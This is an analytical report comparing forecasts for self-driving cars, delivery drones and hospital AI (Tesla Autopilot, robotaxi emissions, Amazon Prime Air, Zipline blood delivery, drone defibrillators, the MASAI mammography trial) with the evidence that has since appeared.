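A more capable system can make drivers less attentive because they almost never have to intervene. The operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was paid to watch the road but looked away. Automatic emergency braking carries less of this risk because it does nothing until a crash is imminent, so the driver has to keep driving.

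Tesla treats the driver as part of the system. In 2016 it said the data were "unequivocal" that Autopilot was safer than purely manual driving "when used in conjunction with driver oversight". That forecast assumes drivers supervise the car, but a regulator needs to know how Autopilot performs with the drivers who actually use it, including those who stop watching. After a later NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings for inattentive drivers, though it did not accept the agency's analysis.

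The same question applies to the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also drives on city streets. The University of Michigan team's short track test cannot settle the question because it did not measure how well drivers supervise the system over months of ordinary use. Tesla could provide much stronger evidence by releasing crash counts and mileage for each type of road, along with the same figures for similar Teslas without the system. Those comparison figures matter because owners who have the system may switch it off when driving gets difficult, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving.

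## Forecasts that self-driving cars would cut emissions

Greenblatt and Saxena (2015), of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, forecast that a self-driving taxi in 2030 would emit 87 to 94 percent less greenhouse gas per mile than a petrol car did in 2014. Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, concluded that automation might nearly halve the energy used by American road transport, or nearly double it. These results are compatible because the first covers emissions per mile for one kind of taxi, while the second covers total national energy use, including the extra driving that automation could cause.

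### The small electric taxi

Greenblatt and Saxena's taxi is electric, runs on cleaner electricity than in 2014, and is no bigger than the trip requires. Taxis cover three to six times as many miles a year as private cars, so cheap electricity soon repays the higher price of an electric car. And because 62 percent of American car miles carry one person, a taxi company could send many customers a very small car. The paper's figures make it possible to separate the effects:

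> full-size electric car: 11 to 23 percent of a 2014 petrol car's emissions per mile
>
> car matched to the number of passengers: × 0.55
>
> small electric taxi: 6 to 13 percent

Electric motors and cleaner power stations would cut emissions per mile by 77 to 89 percent in a full-size car, even with a person driving. Using smaller cars would add only another 5 to 10 percentage points. In its press release, Berkeley Lab attributed almost half of the saving to car size. That is correct if one counts the saving from shrinking a petrol car first and the saving from electrifying it second. But people can already buy electric cars, so it makes more sense to count electrification first when judging automation.

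Some of the emissions savings from electric motors are still due to automation if it leads taxi companies to buy electric cars that nobody would otherwise have bought. Those savings looked large in 2015, when the official projection was that under 1 percent of American cars would run on batteries or hydrogen in 2030. They shrink as more drivers switch to electric cars for other reasons.

### From half to double

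Wadud and colleagues multiplied together the amount of travel, the share of it by road, the energy used per mile and the carbon in the fuel. They assumed that nearly every vehicle was automated, and used 2050 as the basis for their scenarios. They discussed a switch to electric cars but put no number on it, so their range mostly measures what automation might do without a change of fuel. For cars, they estimated these effects:

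| Mechanism | Change in energy use |
|---|---|
| Less congestion | Up to 4% less |
| Smoother driving | 0 to 20% less |
| Following closely on highways | 3 to 25% less |
| Slower acceleration | 5 to 23% less |
| Smaller, lighter cars once crashes are rare | Up to 23% less |
| Matching car size to the trip | 21 to 45% less |
| Sharing cars instead of owning them | 0 to 20% less |
| Faster highway driving | 7 to 22% more |
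| Heavier cars with more comforts | Up to 11% more |
| Cheaper and easier travel | 4 to 60% more |
| Travel by people who now drive little or not at all | 2 to 10% more |

The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. The researchers had simulations and road studies for smoother driving. The best possible driving pattern cut a Renault Clio's fuel use by as much as 34 percent, but by only 15 percent once the simulation included other traffic. A Toyota Prius saved 10 percent, because a hybrid already recovers energy when it brakes. Electric cars do too, so the savings from smooth driving and from electric motors partly overlap.

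The range for close following comes from simple arithmetic. A car close behind another meets less air resistance, and the saving depends on how much of its energy goes on air resistance and how much of its driving is on highways:

> low: 20% less drag × 50% of energy × 33% of miles = 3%
>
> high: 60% less drag × 75% of energy × 55% of miles = 25%

The high estimate assumes a 60 percent drop in drag for every car on every highway, which is generous. None of the cited studies reported a larger drop, and one put the average for two saloon cars a metre apart at only 10 percent.

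### When extra miles cancel the saving

Whether any of these savings reduce the total depends on how much more people drive:

> total energy = (1 − cut in energy per mile) × (1 + extra miles)
>
> break-even extra miles = cut ÷ (1 − cut)

Suppose a household drives 10,000 miles a year and switches to a self-driving car that uses 20 percent less energy per mile. If it then drives 25 percent more (0.20 ÷ 0.80), or 12,500 miles a year, because no one has to steer, it uses as much energy as before. If it drives more than that, it uses more energy than it did with the old car.

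Applying the same sum to the multipliers that Wadud and colleagues published for cars gives their four scenarios:

| Scenario | Energy per mile | Miles driven | Total car energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the savings, little downside | −77% | +67% | −61% |
| Partial automation only | −18% | +11% | −9% |
| Strong effects in both directions | −69% | +68% | −49% |
| No savings, faster and heavier cars | +32% | +65% | +118% |

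With trucks included, they report a fall of about 45 percent in the best scenario and more than a doubling in the worst. They also report that strong effects in both directions cancel out, but their multipliers give that result only without the saving from matching car size to the trip. With that saving, total road energy falls by roughly 30 percent.

Driving rises by about two thirds in both the best and worst scenarios. They differ in the cars used, mainly in their size. Without cars sized to suit each trip, the best scenario's 61 percent saving would shrink to about 30 percent.

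In a policy briefing, Wadud suggested that partial automation might be better for energy use than full self-driving, since it brings some of the savings without making travel as easy. This conflicts with the safety evidence, which is much stronger for Waymo's driverless cars than for partial automation.

### Households with a chauffeur

Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, ran a pilot to find out how much more people would drive if they had self-driving cars. To imitate one, they gave 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. Each household used its own car and could send the chauffeur out alone on errands. Total mileage was 83 percent higher than in the weeks before and after, and trips with only the chauffeur in the car made up 21 percent of the increase.

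Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, repeated this with 43 households around Sacramento, for one or two weeks each. The households paid for fuel, parking and tolls, but not for the chauffeur. Their mileage rose by 60 percent, or 33 percent excluding trips the chauffeur made alone. Most of those trips were to fetch someone or to take the car home, sometimes to avoid paying for parking. Public transport trips fell by about 70 percent, although only nine households had been using it. Households that relied less on cars increased their mileage by 102 percent, compared with 27 percent for the rest.

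If people drive 60 percent more, energy use per mile must fall by 37.5 percent to keep total energy use the same. Some of the extra driving clearly benefited the people who did it, although it counts as a harm in an emissions forecast. Retired people's mileage rose by 121 percent, and several older participants said they could at last go out at night or to unfamiliar places. One person with a disability, who had depended on public transport, cut an hour-long commute in half.

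It is safe to predict that self-driving cars would increase driving, but the increase could be well above or below 60 percent. The experiment's sample was small, 88 percent of participants had a degree, and two thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, and the increase drops to 44 percent without trips that started or ended outside the region. But 70 percent said they would have used a real self-driving car more, partly because they felt awkward with the driver there. The experiment also excluded households without a car, whose driving might have increased most. It could not show whether people would eventually move farther from work, or how much congestion would discourage them from driving if everyone had such a car.

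Wadud and colleagues' upper estimate for the effect of cheaper travel was also about 60 percent. But they did not estimate empty trips separately, so the closer comparison is with the 33 percent increase in Sacramento, which is near the middle of their range.

### Empty robotaxis

Robotaxi companies must report their mileage to California's regulator, including miles driven without a passenger. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analysed 86 million miles that Waymo reported from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars had a passenger for 53.6 percent of those miles. The share started at 36 percent, rose as the service grew, and has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025. The empty miles include those driven while waiting for a request and those driven to collect a passenger. The average trip carried about 1.4 passengers, so few strangers can have been sharing rides.

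Platform Aeronaut, which tracks the same filings, puts the empty share for Zoox, Amazon's much smaller robotaxi company, at 56.7 percent in June 2026.

With passengers in the car for 56 percent of its miles, a robotaxi drives 1.79 miles for each mile of a customer's journey. Multiplying Greenblatt and Saxena's emissions for a full-size electric car by 1.79 shows what this does to the saving:

> electric car driven by its owner: 11 to 23 percent of a 2014 petrol car's emissions
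>
> electric robotaxi, including empty miles: 20 to 41 percent

A ride in a Waymo probably emits much less than the same trip in an old petrol car, but only because Waymo's cars are electric. The miles they drive without passengers cancel part of that benefit. The robotaxi emits 79 percent more than the same electric car driven by its owner.

Waymo compares better if the customer would otherwise have called an Uber. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ordinary ride-hailing cars drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger, so replacing one with a Waymo adds at most 7 percent to the distance driven. If the customer would have walked, the whole trip adds to the distance driven.

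There is little data on which trips robotaxis replace. YipitData, a commercial data firm, studied the electronic receipts of 268 Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the Bay Area who started using Waymo in late 2025. They had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of that year, 72 percent more than riders who never tried Waymo. This suggests that Waymo has replaced many Uber rides, but early users may not be typical, and receipts don't record any walks or bus trips that Waymo replaced.

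### Onboard computing

Wadud and colleagues' list of mechanisms leaves out the electricity that a self-driving car's computers use. In *Data Centers on Wheels*, Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022) modelled the resulting emissions by multiplying the number of cars by each computer's power, the hours driven and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. If a billion cars each drove for an hour a day with a computer drawing 0.84 kilowatts, the computing would emit about 140 million tonnes a year, as much as all the world's data centres did in 2018.

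The effect on a single car is modest. The electric car in Greenblatt and Saxena's 2014 figures uses about 8.3 kilowatt-hours in an hour at 30 mph, so 0.84 kilowatts adds about 10 percent, and would add more in slow city traffic. A 10 percent increase would still cancel half of the largest saving that Wadud and colleagues expect from smoother driving.

These figures are modelled, not measured from working robotaxis, and they exclude the sensors and the manufacture of the computers. The efficiency of chips for self-driving cars has been doubling about every 2.8 years. Sudhakar and colleagues find that it would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the level of data centres in 2018, if 95 percent of cars sold in 2050 drive themselves and the computing workload doubles every three years.

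### Conditions that got lost

In March 2017 Uber sent Greenblatt and Saxena's paper to the European Commission with an email saying that self-driving and electric technology together "could help reduce emissions per vehicle mile by more than 90%". Uber did not mention that this figure also depended on small cars, cleaner electricity and a comparison with a 2014 petrol car. The paper's estimated reduction is 63 to 82 percent when the comparison is with a 2030 hybrid.

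Scientific American went further, reporting that emissions per mile from "light-duty vehicles like passenger cars" could fall by up to 94 percent by 2030. The wording suggests cars in general, but the figure applies only to the small electric taxis.

Uber's email also cited the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, for the claim that shared self-driving cars would reduce the distance driven by 37 percent and emissions by a third. For this claim, Uber did state that the whole city would have to share. It did not mention the Forum's 2015 analysis of Lisbon, which Harb and colleagues cite in their pilot study. In the most extreme case in the Lisbon analysis, where self-driving taxis carry one passenger at a time, the distance driven rose by 90 percent. Waymo's service carries 1.4 passengers a trip, which is much closer to that case than to the one Uber cited.

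Wadud and colleagues warned that governments might need to charge for road use if automation made travel much cheaper. The University of Leeds kept that warning in its press release.

### Scoring the emissions forecasts

| Forecast | Adoption | Effect per use |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Saxena: 87 to 94 percent less per mile in 2030 | None given | Not yet due |
| Greenblatt and Saxena: 65 to 75 million tonnes a year saved at 10 percent of US miles | Cannot be scored: no date | Cannot be scored: adoption far below 10 percent |
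| Wadud and colleagues: road energy nearly halved or nearly doubled | Cannot be scored: assumes nearly every vehicle is automated | Cannot be scored as a total |
| International Transport Forum, as quoted by Uber: a third less emissions | Cannot be scored: no date | Cannot be scored: no city has switched to shared cars |

Greenblatt and Saxena sensibly declined to predict how many taxis there would be in 2030. By February 2026 only 5 percent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). At the savings per mile forecast in their paper, Waymo's 203 million miles a year would cut emissions by at most about 49,000 tonnes a year, before subtracting the miles driven empty. The per-mile forecast also looks doubtful for Waymo, which sends a full-size car even to someone travelling alone.

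Wadud and colleagues called their scenarios illustrations, and Leiby said "We're not sure which way it will go" in an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A range from half to double would contain almost any outcome, so it deserves little credit for accuracy. But the separate estimates for each mechanism can be checked long before 2050, and one already looks too optimistic. In Wadud and colleagues' worst case for shared cars, empty driving would cancel the reduction in travel. They based this partly on a simulation in which empty driving added up to 10 percent to the distance driven, but at Waymo it adds 79 percent.

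## Delivery drones: parcels, blood and defibrillators

In late 2026, drones carry about one in 3,300 of Amazon's American parcels, and the service started several years later than the company's founder had suggested. Medical drones carry far fewer items, but in Rwanda they now routinely deliver blood to hospitals. Both kinds are often fast, but the benefit of that speed depends on what the drone carries, what it replaces and what people do when it arrives.

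### The industry's forecast for 2025

In March 2013 the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, the American drone industry's trade body, published a forecast by the aviation consultant Darryl Jenkins and the academic Bijan Vasigh. AUVSI (2013) predicted that drones would add more than $82.1 billion to the US economy between 2015 and 2025 and create 103,776 jobs by 2025, over 70,000 of them within three years.

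Fortune (2013) reported that the forecast depended on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting its 2015 deadline for letting drones into national airspace. According to AIN's *AUVSI Forecasts Economic Impact of UAS Industry* (2013), the study assumed that drones would begin entering unrestricted airspace in September 2015, as Congress had specified.

The FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and required pilots to keep them within sight. Nearly ten years later, operators still needed a waiver or exemption to fly farther, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. Because the forecast's condition was never fully met, its accuracy cannot be judged.

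Counting the slow growth of parcel delivery against AUVSI would be unfair, because its study put about 90 percent of the potential market in farming and public safety. A farmer can survey a field with a drone that stays in view, so the 2016 rule opened part of that market but did little for deliveries. Even an exact count of drone jobs in 2025 would overstate the benefit, because some of those jobs replaced work in crop-dusting or surveying.

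### Amazon's dates and volumes

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed a prototype delivery drone on American television in December 2013. According to WGBH (2013), he said the drones could be airborne within four to five years, which meant by the end of 2018. The Washington Times (2013) reported this as a much stronger prediction, that drones would be doing "much of the company's product deliveries" within five years.

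Bezos's forecast was literally correct, because Amazon flew a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016, in a private trial with two customers. But viewers would have expected a service they could use, and Amazon did not start one in the United States until late 2022, about four years later than he forecast.

David Carbon, who runs Amazon's drone division, Prime Air, later announced at an event in Seattle that it would deliver 500 million packages a year by the end of the decade. Daily Hive's *Amazon to use drones to deliver 500 million packages annually by 2030* put that at about 6 percent of the packages Amazon delivered in 2022. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the yearly figure in 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says*, although the company has also described the goal as 500 million packages "globally by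 the end of the decade", which could be read as a running total.

In November 2026 Amazon said that its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day, a figure quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). Each flight carries one delivery, so:

> 6,000 × 365 = 2.2 million deliveries a year
>
> 500 million ÷ 2.2 million = about 230 times the current volume

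To reach 500 million deliveries a year in four years, Amazon would have to roughly quadruple its deliveries every year. Amazon told the FAA that it projected up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six planned sites in Florida. At that rate, the target would take about 1,370 sites, all flying at full capacity every day. FreightWaves reports that Amazon has more than 85 same-day warehouses that can serve as launch pads. If 85 warehouses each made 1,000 drone deliveries a day, the total would be about 31 million a year. The target is not yet due, but meeting it would require either many more sites or much busier ones than Amazon has described to the FAA.

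In August 2026 Amazon had 11 American sites in seven states and planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, according to Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air targets 500 US towns by end of 2026*, compared the 500 towns with the 11 sites, which makes the growth look 45-fold. Amazon calls the growth sixfold, because each site covers about 175 square miles and already reaches several towns. If new sites reach as many towns as the old ones, Amazon would need about 66 sites in all.

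Even if Amazon meets its target for the number of towns served, that number shows where people can order by drone, not how many do. Not every address in a served postcode is eligible. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream*, notes that Amazon has not said how many deliveries it expects each day in the new areas. Jassy's forecast of 30 million customers within reach by the end of the year also measures availability, as does the plan by Walmart and its partner Wing, Alphabet's drone company, to reach 40 million by 2027.

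### Rules, technology and cost

In 2013 Amazon blamed the FAA for the wait for drone delivery. But Bezos told an interviewer that same week that the hard part was making the drone reliable enough never to land on somebody's head.

Both were right about the early years. The FAA's methods for approving aircraft were designed for aircraft with a pilot on board, so Amazon had to build its safety standards from scratch. But Amazon also caused part of the delay attributed to regulation. Former employees told Herrera that the company had treated the project as a technical problem and hired too few people who understood aviation regulation. When Amazon replaced the project's founder with Carbon, a former Boeing executive, in 2020, many of the original staff left and the work stalled again.

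Flight rules explain much less of the shortfall since October 2024, when the FAA approved Amazon's current drone, the MK30, to fly beyond its operator's sight. A general rule for such flights, Part 108, would spare companies from seeking individual permission. The FAA missed its September 2024 deadline for proposing the rule and published a draft in August 2025, which made the final version due on 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under White House review on 3 December. The main dispute is over right of way, because the draft would in some places require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone.

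Part 108 could make it quicker to open sites, but the MK30 would still have a range of about seven miles and carry no more than five pounds. The drone also needs open space to drop a parcel, so Amazon flies mostly in suburbs. Fortune (2026) lists trees, landscaping and inflatable pools among the obstacles. Residents complained about the buzzing in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. Amazon has since left both places, though Herrera does not say that the complaints were the reason.

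Cost may be the largest obstacle, but the public figures are poor. In 2022 Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents projected a figure of $63 a package for 2025. DroneXL (2024) describes this as the cost of each delivery, whereas Molla's *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more* describes it as the loss. With a fee of $9.99, the first reading implies a loss of about $53 and the second a cost of about $73. Amazon has not published what a delivery costs now, but it has cut the price for Prime members to $2.99, or nothing on orders of $50 or more. If a delivery still cost $63, then 500 million of them would cost over $31 billion a year, so Amazon would have to cut costs enormously to meet its volume target. The retail analyst Sucharita Kodali told Fortune that the service was "still an experiment".

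Crashes could slow it further. Two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona in autumn 2025, and another crashed in a garden in Darlington, England, in July 2026. US federal regulators are also investigating collisions with an internet cable and an apartment building. In November 2026, a drone hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage near Detroit after making a delivery, then became tangled in power lines. The FAA opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), and the NTSB was also investigating (Aviation Week, 2026, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

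These incidents don't show that drones are more dangerous than vans, which also hit people and property. Comparing them would require figures for injuries and damage per parcel for both, and Amazon has not published these for its drones. But the tolerable crash rate falls as the number of flights grows, because one crash per million flights would mean about two crashes a year now and 500 a year at Amazon's target.

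### Emissions per parcel

Daily Hive's description of Amazon's drones as "zero-emission" is true only at the point of delivery, because generating electricity for the batteries and running the warehouse produce emissions.

Stolaroff, Samaras and colleagues (2018) also counted those sources in *Energy use and life cycle greenhouse gas emissions of drones for commercial package delivery*. They modelled a small drone carrying half a kilogram and a large one carrying eight kilograms, and compared each with a diesel delivery truck in California, which had fairly clean electricity, and in Missouri, which relied heavily on coal.

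| Emissions per parcel, compared with a diesel truck | California | Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 54% less | 23% less |
| Large drone | 9% less | 50% more |

The drones used less energy than the truck to move a package one kilometre. But a truck delivers many parcels on one trip, while a drone flies out and back for each one. The drones in the study could also serve customers only within about four kilometres, so a company would need many more warehouses to cover a city, and the electricity and heating for those warehouses cancelled much of the saving. Stolaroff and colleagues concluded that companies should keep drones small and add as little warehouse space as possible. Amazon limits extra warehouse space by flying from warehouses it already uses, but its MK30 drone is large, weighing 80 pounds and carrying at most five.

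Later measurements confirm that a very small drone needs little energy. In *Drone flight data reveal energy and greenhouse gas emissions savings for very small package delivery*, Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) flew a quadcopter 188 times at various speeds and loads. Delivering half a kilogram took about 0.33 megajoules, roughly the electricity a 10-watt bulb uses in nine hours, and caused about 70 grams of greenhouse gas emissions. Of the alternatives they considered, only an electric cargo bicycle emitted less. Their result can't simply be scaled up to the MK30, which is many times heavier but has wings that help it in forward flight.

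Kirschstein's *Comparison of energy demands of drone-based and ground-based parcel delivery services* (2020) found that switching entirely to drones would increase energy use in most cases, especially in cities, where a van's stops are close together. In the countryside, and in moderate weather, drones used about as much energy as electric vans.

These results differ largely because the studies assume different alternatives to drone delivery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone delivery emits 300 grams. If the customer would otherwise have driven four miles to a shop in a car that emits 400 grams a mile, the drone saves 1,300 grams. But if a van was going to pass the house anyway, removing one parcel from it might save only 20 grams, so the drone adds 280. Dividing the van's emissions equally among its parcels overstates this saving, because the van still drives its route with one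 parcel fewer.

For Amazon's service, the alternative is often a driver using their own car instead. Herrera reports that the company uses such drivers for its fastest deliveries, and their trips are less efficient than a van's round. Replacing one of them with a drone could well cut emissions, but extra flights are likely to offset some of the saving. According to FreightWaves, Amazon's management says customers are more likely to complete an order when promised faster delivery. Some drones will therefore carry things that nobody would otherwise have bought, or that would have waited for the next van. Amazon could settle much of this by publishing what each drone delivery replaced and how much electricity it used.

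### Blood in Rwanda

Getting a delivery an hour earlier can matter far more for blood than for shampoo. Hospitals can't stock plenty of every blood type because red cells last only about six weeks. Before drones, Rwandan hospitals sent a vehicle to a regional blood centre when they ran short. Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to them in late 2016. Its small fixed-wing aircraft drop packages by parachute, so a hospital doesn't need a runway or a pilot.

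Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) tested two of the expected benefits in *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda*. They examined 12,733 drone orders from 20 health facilities between 2017 and 2019, 43 percent of them emergencies. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public body, funded the study.

The average drone delivery took 49.6 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than the estimated driving time and 98 minutes faster than the times in road delivery records. Neither comparison was a randomised trial, and hospitals did not send a car and a drone for the same order. But moderate errors in the road times would not eliminate such a large gap.

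To measure waste, the researchers compared the number of units that expired each month before and after drone deliveries began. They estimated 7.1 fewer expired units a month (confidence interval 2.4 to 11.8), a 67 percent reduction after a year. The likely reason is that a hospital that can get blood within an hour can keep less in stock. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, better stock-keeping introduced at the same time could account for some of the fall.

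The study did not measure whether more patients survived. A delivery that came 79 minutes sooner might have made no difference if the doctor already had enough blood to start treatment, or if the patient needed a surgeon more than a transfusion.

Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues studied that question in *Leapfrogging for Last-Mile Delivery in Health Care*, a working paper from a team based largely at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They examined deaths from heavy bleeding after childbirth. Such bleeding can kill within hours, and doctors often treat it with transfusions. Rwandan hospitals joined the drone service at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in deaths at hospitals that had joined with changes at those that had not yet done so. Zipline cites the research as evidence that these deaths fell by 51 percent at the hospitals it serves.

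This is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a national improvement in maternity care would show up in both groups. It is still weaker than a randomised trial. If hospitals that joined early were also improving their staffing or referrals faster than the others, their deaths might have fallen faster even without drones. The percentage also leaves out the number of deaths. A halving could mean 50 deaths instead of 100 or two instead of four, and chance could easily produce the second. The result makes it plausible that the drones have saved mothers' lives, but this is much less certain than the finding that they deliver blood quickly.

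Zipline's blood service did better on adoption than the parcel companies, with far fewer flights. The orders in Nisingizwe's study average about a dozen a day, compared with Amazon's 6,000. A country needs a limited amount of blood, so a small fleet can meet a large share of the demand. Also, Zipline's main customer was a government that wanted the service and controlled the airspace.

### Defibrillators in Sweden

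Minutes matter even more in a cardiac arrest. A defibrillator can restore a normal heart rhythm with an electric shock. Until that shock, a patient's chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 percentage points a minute without chest compressions, and by about 3 to 4 points with them. Public defibrillators are designed for untrained people, so a bystander could use one delivered by drone before the ambulance arrives.

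*Time to Delivery of an Automated External Defibrillator Using a Drone for Simulated Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrests* (Claesson et al., 2017) reports 18 drone flights from a fire station in Norrtälje, north of Stockholm, to places where people had previously had cardiac arrests. The drone typically arrived 5 minutes 21 seconds after dispatch. Ambulances had taken 22 minutes to reach the real emergencies, so the median reduction was 16 minutes 39 seconds. But the researchers had chosen an area with slow ambulances, no patient was waiting for the drone, and nobody had to decide whether the call was really a cardiac arrest.

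In the summer of 2020, researchers sent drones to real emergencies in western Sweden. *Automated external defibrillators delivered by drones to patients with suspected out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Schierbeck et al., 2022) reported 14 suitable alerts. Drones took off for 12 of them and delivered 11 defibrillators, seven of them before the ambulance arrived. The median time saved was 1 minute 52 seconds.

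The larger follow-up ran from April 2021 to May 2022 and used five drones in an area with about 200,000 people. The Swedish Heart-Lung Foundation, a charity, funded it. Schierbeck and colleagues published the results in *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival in real-life suspected out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (2023), which makes it possible to follow each step from alert to survival:

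| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for a suspected cardiac arrest | 211 | |
| Drone took off | 72 | 34% |
| Defibrillator delivered | 58 | 81% |
| Drone arrived before the ambulance | 37 | 67% of the 55 with both times recorded |
| Patient really was in cardiac arrest | 18 | 49% |
| Someone attached the defibrillator | 6 | 33% |
| Defibrillator gave a shock | 2 | 33% |
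| Patient alive after 30 days | 1 | 50% |

When the drone arrived before the ambulance, its median lead was 3 minutes 14 seconds. That is about a fifth of the time saved in the simulation, mostly because ambulances reach people in these towns much sooner than they reached the places around Norrtälje. A drone service in a remote area might save more minutes per emergency, but it would also have fewer emergencies within range.

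The survivor was probably a 71-year-old man who collapsed while shovelling snow in Trollhättan in December 2021. The drone delivered the defibrillator in just over three minutes, and a doctor who happened to be driving past used it. Without the doctor, the delivery might have made no difference. In 12 of the 18 real cardiac arrests where the drone arrived first, nobody attached the device. One reason may be that a person alone with the patient has to stop chest compressions to fetch it.

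One survivor is also not quite the same as one life saved, since the ambulance might have arrived in time. If the two patients who received shocks each got them 3 minutes 14 seconds earlier than they otherwise would have, the rates above give a rough estimate:

> without chest compressions: 2 patients × 3.2 minutes × 7 to 10 points = 0.4 to 0.6 lives
>
> with chest compressions: 2 patients × 3.2 minutes × 3 to 4 points = 0.2 to 0.3 lives

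Five drones probably saved less than one life in about 13 months, although with only two patients the true figure could be none or two. The study was too small to detect an effect on survival across the region.

Some of the losses in the table are unavoidable, because dispatchers have to send help before they can be sure that a patient is in cardiac arrest, and many alerts will be for something else. Others look fixable, and the largest of those have little to do with the drone's speed. If the drones had taken off for every alert and the later steps had gone the same way, about six patients would have received shocks instead of two. If someone had also attached the defibrillator in every real arrest, the number would have been nearly 18. A faster drone would help mainly in the third of cases in which the ambulance arrived first, and would add perhaps a minute to the drone's lead in the rest.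 Drones that can fly in worse weather, and dispatchers who talk the caller through fetching and attaching the device, would probably save more people than faster drones would.

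## AI in hospitals: cancer screening and sepsis alerts

In January 2026, researchers published the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released software in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it in 2021, when outside researchers reported that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at one hospital system.

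### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which scans need two readers. The software, Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas on the image. In the trial, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

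About a tenth of scans should get each score, so the sorting rule largely determines how much work it saves:

> without AI: 100 scans × 2 readers = 200 readings
>
> with AI: 90 scans × 1 reader + 10 scans × 2 readers = 110 readings, or 45 percent fewer

MASAI reported 44 percent less reading work. The harder question was whether removing most of the second readings would let more cancers through.

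| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 12 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial met its aim of ruling out a rate more than 20 percent higher, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer republished as *AI-supported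 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12 percent reduction as a finding and omits the confidence interval.

The clearer gain came at screening, where radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers and raised hardly any more false alarms. How much this helped the women depends on the kind of cancers found. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, with 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Later screening would probably have found many of the 65 extra cancers, so those women got earlier treatment, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. In July 2026 an expert panel noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had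 not reached the lymph nodes, which it took as a sign of genuine benefit. The next round of screening will be a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI found them early.

MASAI does not show whether AI saves lives, and Gommers and colleagues report no result for deaths. In an earlier Swedish sample, 8 percent of women with interval cancer died of it or developed metastatic disease. Applying that share to the trial gives a sense of scale:

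> 11 fewer interval cancers × 8% = about 1 woman

Even a trial of 100,000 women could not detect a difference that small. Earlier treatment of the extra cancers might prevent more deaths, but finding out would take many years of follow-up.

### Forecasts from stored mammograms

The 8 percent figure comes from *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), which was also a forecast of what a trial might find. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, and three colleagues ran an earlier version of Transpara on the last scans read as clear for 429 women who then developed interval cancer. In 83 cases, the software gave the top score and marked the right spot, and radiologists could see at least a faint sign of cancer in retrospect. That suggested the software could reduce interval cancers by up to 19 percent.

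But the top score covers a tenth of all scans, and no programme could recall that many women. The possible reduction was 11 percent at a threshold that would recall 4 percent of women, and 5 percent at one that would recall 1 percent. MASAI's radiologists recalled about 2 percent of the AI group, so the forecast for the trial would have been between 5 and 11 percent. The observed reduction of 12 percent is close to that range, but its confidence interval includes all three forecasts and no reduction.

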